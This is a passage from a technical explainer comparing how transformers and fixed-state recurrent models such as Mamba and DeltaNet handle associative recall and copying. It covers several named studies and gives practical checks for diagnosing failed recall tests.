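Multiplying accuracy by the number of pairs gives the number each model recalled. For Mamba-2, this is about 29, 51, 61 and 62. The last 32 pairs raised the number recalled by only about one, as expected if the state is full. But the averages include runs in which training went badly. Mamba-2's accuracy over all four settings ranged from 14% to 87%, depending only on the random seed for the initial weights and the order of the training data.

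The layout of the test also favours the bilateral design. All the pairs come at the start, so 128 pairs fill the first 256 tokens. Log-linear attention has merged those tokens into one block by the time the queries begin, so all the pairs share a single state. The bilateral design's second set of blocks spreads the pairs over several states, the fullest of which holds about half of them. The design also helps outside this layout. In language models with about 366 million parameters, it raised the average score on six retrieval tasks at 6,144 tokens from 27% to 50%. A transformer of similar size scored 59%.

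### Copying by matching several tokens

Copying a whole string is more demanding than MQAR, and a long enough string will exceed the capacity of a fixed-size state. A transformer has enough memory to copy the string, but it needs a way to track its position in it.

Suppose the string is c a b a d and the model has already reproduced c a. Matching only the last token, a, leaves two candidates for the next token, b and d, while matching the last two, c a, leaves only b. The transformer that Jelassi and colleagues construct matches the last n tokens.

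Its first layer collects those tokens at each position. The heads average the tokens in short windows of different lengths, and subtraction recovers the individual tokens. For example, three times the average of the last three tokens minus twice the average of the last two gives the token two places back. The second layer then compares the latest n tokens with the n tokens before each position in the original string and copies the token at the matching position.

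The method can go wrong only if the same n tokens occur twice in the string. A string of length L has fewer than L²/2 pairs of starting points. If its symbols are random and come from an alphabet of D, any given pair matches with probability 1/D^n. The chance of an error is therefore below L²/D^n. For 300 random letters and n = 5, this is

300² / 26⁵ = 90,000 / 11,881,376 ≈ 0.8%

With n = 4, the bound rises to about 20%.

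Transformers seem to learn something similar. Jelassi and colleagues inserted repeated sequences into a trained model's test strings. Repeats of up to four tokens had little effect on accuracy, but it fell once they reached five, which suggests that the model was matching about five tokens.

### Learning to copy

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. The transformers needed about 100 times fewer training samples than Mamba for strings of up to 300 letters, and about 10 times fewer for strings of up to 30. In these figures, a string is correct only if every letter is right. Mamba's accuracy on individual letters improved gradually, so this measure makes its progress look more sudden than it was.

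In a second experiment, all models learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters and were then tested on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately. The transformers' accuracy declined more slowly, at a rate that depended on their position encoding. The best encoding, Hard-ALiBi, restricts some heads to the last few tokens and gives the others no position information. A transformer with this encoding copied strings of up to 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

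Mamba failed just beyond 50 letters because it had learned a way of copying that worked only for the lengths it was trained on, not because its memory was full. Sixty random letters carry about 282 bits, which would fit in nine 32-bit numbers, and in the first experiment Mamba eventually learned to copy 300 letters.

### When the key comes first

Jelassi and colleagues also tested lookup with a key of several tokens. The model receives a text and a key taken from it, and must output the tokens that followed the key in the text. They ran the test with the key after the text and with it before. They trained all models on texts of up to 30 tokens.

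When the key comes at the end, the model has to store the whole text because it might need any part of it. Transformers lost only a little accuracy on texts of up to 100 tokens, while Mamba and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, did poorly beyond the training length.

Putting the key at the start reversed the result. The fixed-state models handled longer texts perfectly, matching the Hard-ALiBi transformer and beating transformers with two other position encodings. They only had to store the key and copy what followed when it appeared. Mamba's million-token induction result probably reflects the same advantage.

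### The phone-book test

Jelassi and colleagues then compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same ordinary text with the same tokenizer. Mamba had slightly better perplexity at a given size.

The models read a list of random names and phone numbers, such as "John Powell: 609-323-7777", followed by two worked examples and a question about one of the names. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba (2.8 billion). As with the AR hits, overall perplexity did not reveal the weakness. This order is harder for a fixed-size state because the name in question comes after the phone book.

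The results were similar for ordinary text, which the smallest Pythia model copied much better than the largest Mamba model. When Jelassi and colleagues shuffled the words, both families got worse, but Mamba declined more, and its largest model failed on every string of 300 tokens. Shuffled text is harder to compress, so this is consistent with a memory limit but does not prove one, since Lindqvist and Orvieto later taught a linear attention model to copy long passages by fine-tuning it.

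Hybrids do well on the phone-book test too. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) combined Mamba-2 with attention in an 8-billion-parameter model. The model was nearly perfect on phone books of up to 4,000 tokens, the length of its training texts, and also answered every question correctly at 5,500 tokens.

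## Finding the cause of a failed test

A model may fail a recall test because its state is too small, or because of a badly chosen learning rate, a missing component or unsuitable training examples. The last three causes are easier to check and fix, so a tester should rule them out first.

### Reading the score

The score itself needs checking first. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, used a version of MQAR with up to 32 pairs and only 26 possible values. Blind guessing scores 1/26, or 3.8%. A model that remembers which values appeared, but not which keys they belong to, does better. If it outputs one of 32 values at random, it sometimes picks the right pair, and sometimes picks another pair that happens to have the same value:

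1/32 + 31/32 × 1/26 ≈ 0.0685

A score of 7% is therefore no evidence of recall.

Boesch and Wee also tested trained models on sequences in which they had swapped the values between keys, while still counting the original values as correct. A model that reads the pairs gives the new values, so its score should fall to chance. Their best-known example, a delta-rule model with a short convolution, fell from 98.3% to 3.7%. One-layer attention scored between 11% and 17%, which looks better than chance with 32 pairs, but swapping the values did not change its score, so it had not learned to read the pairs.

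Results from a few training runs can also be misleading. In the first three runs, recall for DeltaNet, a linear attention model with the delta rule, was 32 percentage points higher than for a version that also lets its state decay. After 20 runs of each, the averages were 56.1% and 51.8%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Individual DeltaNet runs ranged from 9% to 93%. When runs tend to either succeed or fail like this, Boesch and Wee report the number that succeed, usually out of ten, instead of the average.

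Koren and colleagues report only the best run for each setting, because they want to know whether a model of a given size can recall the pairs at all. If the best run succeeds but most runs fail, the problem is in training.

### Learning rate

The learning rate controls how far each training step changes a model's weights. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto trained more than 3,000 models to see how much the learning rate matters. Their MQAR sequences ranged from 64 tokens with 4 pairs to 512 tokens with 64 pairs, and their models were 64 to 2,048 dimensions wide.

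Two-layer attention models did well on MQAR over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored close to 100% within a narrow range and close to zero at most other rates, so the rates tried in *Zoology* could have fallen outside that range. With a finer search, Mamba solved MQAR on sequences much longer than its width, which earlier results had suggested it could not do. On the copying task, Mamba also did well only within a similarly narrow range.

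Tuning was not enough for every model. Hyena improved but still did worse than attention at small widths, as one would expect if its fixed filters are the problem.

The control is to tune the learning rate separately for each model and check that scores get worse both above and below the best rate. If the best rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the search should continue past it.

DeltaNet needed about as little care in training as attention, while Mamba-2 needed only slightly less than Mamba. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect decay is responsible. If a state keeps 95% of its contents at each step, only 0.6% of an input's effect remains after 100 steps, so training gets very little signal about how to store that input. They did not test this explanation directly.

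### Missing components

A model can also fail because it cannot join a value to the key before it. In Okpekpe and Orvieto's test, one-layer attention scored 2%, however wide they made it. It scored 99% when they added a short convolution, which supplies the preceding token, to the attention keys. Adding the convolution only to the queries left the score at 2%.

Mamba's short convolutional filter covers four tokens by default. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Aryaman Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) varied the filter's length in two-layer Mamba models trained on sequences with 32 pairs and one query. The models failed to learn the task with no filter or a one-token filter, but learned it with filters of at least two tokens, the shortest length that includes the previous token.

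To find out how the trained models worked, the researchers changed the key in the input so that the models could no longer answer. They then copied the activations at one position from a run with the correct key into the run with the wrong key. If this restored the answer, those activations carried the missing information.

In transformers, restoring the second layer's input at the value's position recovered the answer. The first layer had copied the key there, as the induction circuit requires. In Mamba, the first layer usually did the whole lookup. In nine of the ten working models, its convolution carried information about the key to the next key rather than to the value. In the sequence A 2 C 4, for example, it carries A to the position of C, where the filter covers both A and 2.

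### The dispute over the convolution

Okpekpe and Orvieto got a very different result when they removed the convolution from a one-layer Mamba. With careful tuning, the model still scored 98%. They concluded that Mamba's ability comes mainly from its selective SSM.

One possible explanation is the amount of training. Aryaman Arora and colleagues made 16 passes over about 100,000 sequences with one query each, for a total of about 1.6 million training answers. Okpekpe and Orvieto made 50 passes over 100,000 sequences with at least four queries each, for a total of at least 20 million. This explanation is a guess, because the tasks and models differed in other ways too. A lack of tuning is not an obvious explanation, since both groups searched over learning rates.

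Boesch and Wee tested the convolution in several small one-layer models, each with a state of 1,024 values and about 29,000 parameters. The convolution adds about 500 parameters and no recurrent state. Gated DeltaNet combines the delta rule with decay. RWKV-7, a successor to RWKV, has a similar step that erases old information, and they also tested it without that step. The table gives average recall of 32 pairs in percent, with a dash for results they did not report.

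| Model | No convolution | Convolution | No convolution, tuned | Convolution, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 51.8 | 98.3 | 87.0 | 99.9 |
| RWKV-7 | 65.3 | 99.2 | – | 100.0 |
| RWKV-7 without erasing | 39.0 | 95.8 | – | 99.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 15.1 | 59.2 | 17.2 | – |

Tuning the learning rate removed most of the convolution's apparent benefit for Gated DeltaNet. The remaining 13-point gap may still overstate the benefit, because the best learning rate without a convolution was the highest one Boesch and Wee tried. Tuning barely helped Mamba-2, but its scores come from a rewritten version that trained poorly. The official version, with its convolution, reached 86.7% at the shared learning rate and 95.5% after tuning.

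The table also shows how a missing convolution can distort other comparisons. Erasing raised RWKV-7's score by 26 points without the convolution but by only 3 points with it. Someone who compared Mamba-2 with a delta-rule model that lacked a convolution could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the delta rule.

A fair comparison therefore changes one component at a time and keeps the state size the same. The test also has to be hard enough to show differences between models. When Boesch and Wee increased the width to 128, every model solved every setting.

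Whether a model needs a convolution also depends on the task. Aryaman Arora and colleagues designed a test in which related tokens can be several places apart, as in "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the answer is John. A convolution over neighboring tokens is less useful here. Mamba learned this task without a convolution, giving the correct answer an average probability of 93.4% at a width of 256. It used a two-layer induction mechanism like a transformer's.

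### Training at different distances

Even a well-tuned model with a convolution can fail if its training examples are too hard to learn from. Boesch and Wee gave two-layer models just four pairs, followed by distractors and a single query. Attention scored 100%, but Gated DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and Mamba-2 stayed at chance, about 2%, on sequences of 64, 128 and 256 tokens.

Boesch and Wee concluded that the models had never learned to store the pairs and ignore the distractors. A full state can't explain the failure, because similar models had stored 32 pairs. Gradual forgetting doesn't fit well either, because the scores were no better on the shorter sequences.

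They then trained the model with a distance curriculum, varying the distance between the pairs and the query from zero up to the full distance, but always tested at the full distance. Short distances let the model learn to look up a value before it has to protect that value from many distractors. With the architecture unchanged, accuracy rose from 2.1% to 100% in the best runs.

Seven of ten runs scored above 80% with the curriculum. When Boesch and Wee instead kept the distance fixed and asked about all four pairs in each sequence, only one of ten did. With both changes, six did. Asking more questions per sequence therefore helped little, and the range of distances seems to have mattered most. These models could read the sequence in both directions. A version that read only forwards, as ordinary language models do, scored above 80% in five of ten runs with both changes.

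Longer sequences needed a more careful schedule. At 256 tokens, choosing distances at random failed in all nine runs, but raising the maximum distance gradually worked in four of five. At 512 tokens, the gradual schedule failed in all six runs. Boesch and Wee then raised the distance only while the model's accuracy stayed above 60%, and all six runs succeeded.

They report that this kind of schedule also helped language models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters that they had converted from transformers. But those models recalled only the tokens used in the recall training and were at chance on others. A tester should therefore hold back some keys and values for the final test.

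### State size

If none of these causes explains the failure, the state may be full. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured how many pairs linear attention models can recall at different state sizes. With a vocabulary of 8,192, the models recalled about one pair for every 32 state values, so a state of 1,024 values was enough for about 32 pairs. Increasing the number of parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million at a fixed state size made little difference.

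With a vocabulary of 32,768, each pair took about 36 state values. This fits the logarithmic growth that Koren and colleagues derived, which predicts 32 × 15/13 ≈ 37.

Lindqvist and Orvieto used this ratio to predict that one layer from their language models, with 131,072 state values, would have a capacity of about 3,600 pairs. They trained a single layer on MQAR, gradually adding pairs until each sequence had 4,096. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 of them and plain linear attention recalled 3,018.

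This is a lot of recall for one layer, but far less than the counting argument allows. With a vocabulary of 8,192 split evenly between keys and values, each key-value pair takes 12 + 12 = 24 bits. If each state value has 16 bits, 32 state values can hold 512 bits. The models store about 5% of what would fit with a perfect code.

Koren and colleagues explain this in terms of hashing. A hash table stores each item under a short code computed from its key. In their account, Mamba's token vectors act as these codes, and interference between them limits how many pairs the state can hold.

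They checked this in trained models. The state looked like random numbers. But when they multiplied it by matrices built from the model's weights, they got a table with a row for each possible value and a column for each key. The largest entries were at the pairs that had appeared in the sequence.

From this mechanism they derived a formula for the chance of recalling a value correctly in MQAR:

p ≈ Φ(√(ND / (1.25F + N)) - √(2 ln V))

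Here F is the number of pairs, V the vocabulary size, D the width of the model and N the number of state values per channel. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first square root measures how far the correct token's score stands out from the noise. The second is roughly the highest score that any of V wrong tokens will reach by chance.

With 16 pairs, a vocabulary of 1,024 and N = 32, the formula gives 28% recall at width 16, 76% at width 32 and 99% at width 64. Koren and colleagues derived the formula for a simplified Mamba with no gates or decay. The full model followed the same curve after they roughly halved the constant 1.25.

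The theory also predicts that layers can substitute for state size, and small simplified models confirmed this. One layer with N = 12 recalled about as much as two with N = 6 or four with N = 3. Okpekpe and Orvieto found no such equivalence when they trained full Mamba models to copy. Two models with 150 million parameters gave these results:

| Layers | Width | Copying accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1,024 | 16% |
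| 12 | 1,408 | 100% |

The deeper model did far worse, even though it had about 45% more total state if both models used the same N. Extra state helps only if the model learns to use it during training.

Lindqvist and Orvieto found a clear case of unused memory when they trained single layers with equally large states to copy 4,096 random tokens. DeltaNet got 3,701 right, but Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which has a separate decay rate for each channel, got only 1,988. In about 44% of KDA's key channels, more than half of the stored information disappeared at every step.

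To check whether the state is full, a tester can vary the number of pairs and the state size separately. If it is full, accuracy should fall smoothly as the number of pairs grows, and a state four times as large should handle about four times as many pairs. If a model fails with far fewer than one pair per 32 state values, another cause is more likely.

### What ordinary pretraining teaches

A language model may have enough state for recall and still not learn to use it from ordinary text. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models with about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of educational web pages. They compared softmax attention with four kinds of linear attention, including DeltaNet and KDA. The table shows the softmax model's average loss and how much higher the linear models' losses were. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

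| Tokens | Softmax loss | Extra loss of linear models |
|---|---|---|
| Not AR hits | 2.39 | -0.02 to 0.04 |
| AR hits, pair last seen under 512 tokens ago | 0.77 | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| AR hits, 512 or more tokens ago | 1.45 | 0.33 to 0.56 |

An extra loss of 0.56 means that the softmax model gave the correct token about 1.75 times as much probability on (geometric) average.

The gap depended on whether the text contained an exact cue. Lindqvist and Orvieto also looked at rare words that appeared for a second time at least 512 tokens after the first. The linear models' extra loss was 0.52 to 0.85 when the word before the rare word was the same both times, and 0.02 to 0.20 when it was different.

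This weakness can be hard to see with ordinary questions. In a question-answering test, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answers in the source documents with random words so that the models could not rely on memorized facts. When given the original question, the softmax attention model produced the replacement 16.4% of the time and the KDA model 14.4%. When given the four words just before the replacement in the document, they produced it 73.8% and 60.3% of the time.

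The difference was much larger for copying. The models read a passage of 2,048 tokens and then predicted each token of an exact repeat. Softmax attention got 95.4% right and DeltaNet got 56%. DeltaNet could predict about half the tokens without seeing the first copy, so it gained very little from it. With a passage of 4,096 tokens, it gained almost nothing.

Lindqvist and Orvieto then fine-tuned DeltaNet on copying. Its accuracy at 4,096 tokens rose to 99.8% with the same state size, so the earlier failure was not due to the state being too small. Fine-tuning is a good way to find out whether a model *can* copy, but here it badly damaged the model's ordinary predictions, reducing its accuracy on unseen text from 49.4% to 22.4%.

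They also tried two milder changes during the last 20% of pretraining. The first repeated some sentences later in the same text, which raised the share of AR hits from 1.7% to 2.9%. The second gave extra weight, up to five times the normal amount, to tokens whose predicted probability was at least 2.7 times as high with the full context as with a window of at most 512 tokens.

Together, the changes raised the linear models' average accuracy by 18.5 percentage points at extracting facts from documents and by 5.2 points at answering questions. But they also raised average perplexity on two language modeling tests by 2.0. Most of this increase seems to come from reweighting. KDA's perplexity started at 27.8, and repetition alone raised it by 0.3, reweighting alone by 1.3, and both together by 1.9. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

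Using both changes throughout pretraining worked better still. KDA's extraction accuracy reached 48.9%, compared with 39.1% when the changes came only at the end and 21.0% without them. The increase in perplexity was about the same. A softmax model with standard training scored 52.1%.

When both changes came at the end of training, all four linear models overtook the standard softmax model on AR hits at least 512 tokens away. But softmax attention also improved with the same training, and the linear models' loss was still 0.22 to 0.34 higher than that of the improved softmax model. The gap had previously ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, so better training data removed only about a third of the difference between architectures.
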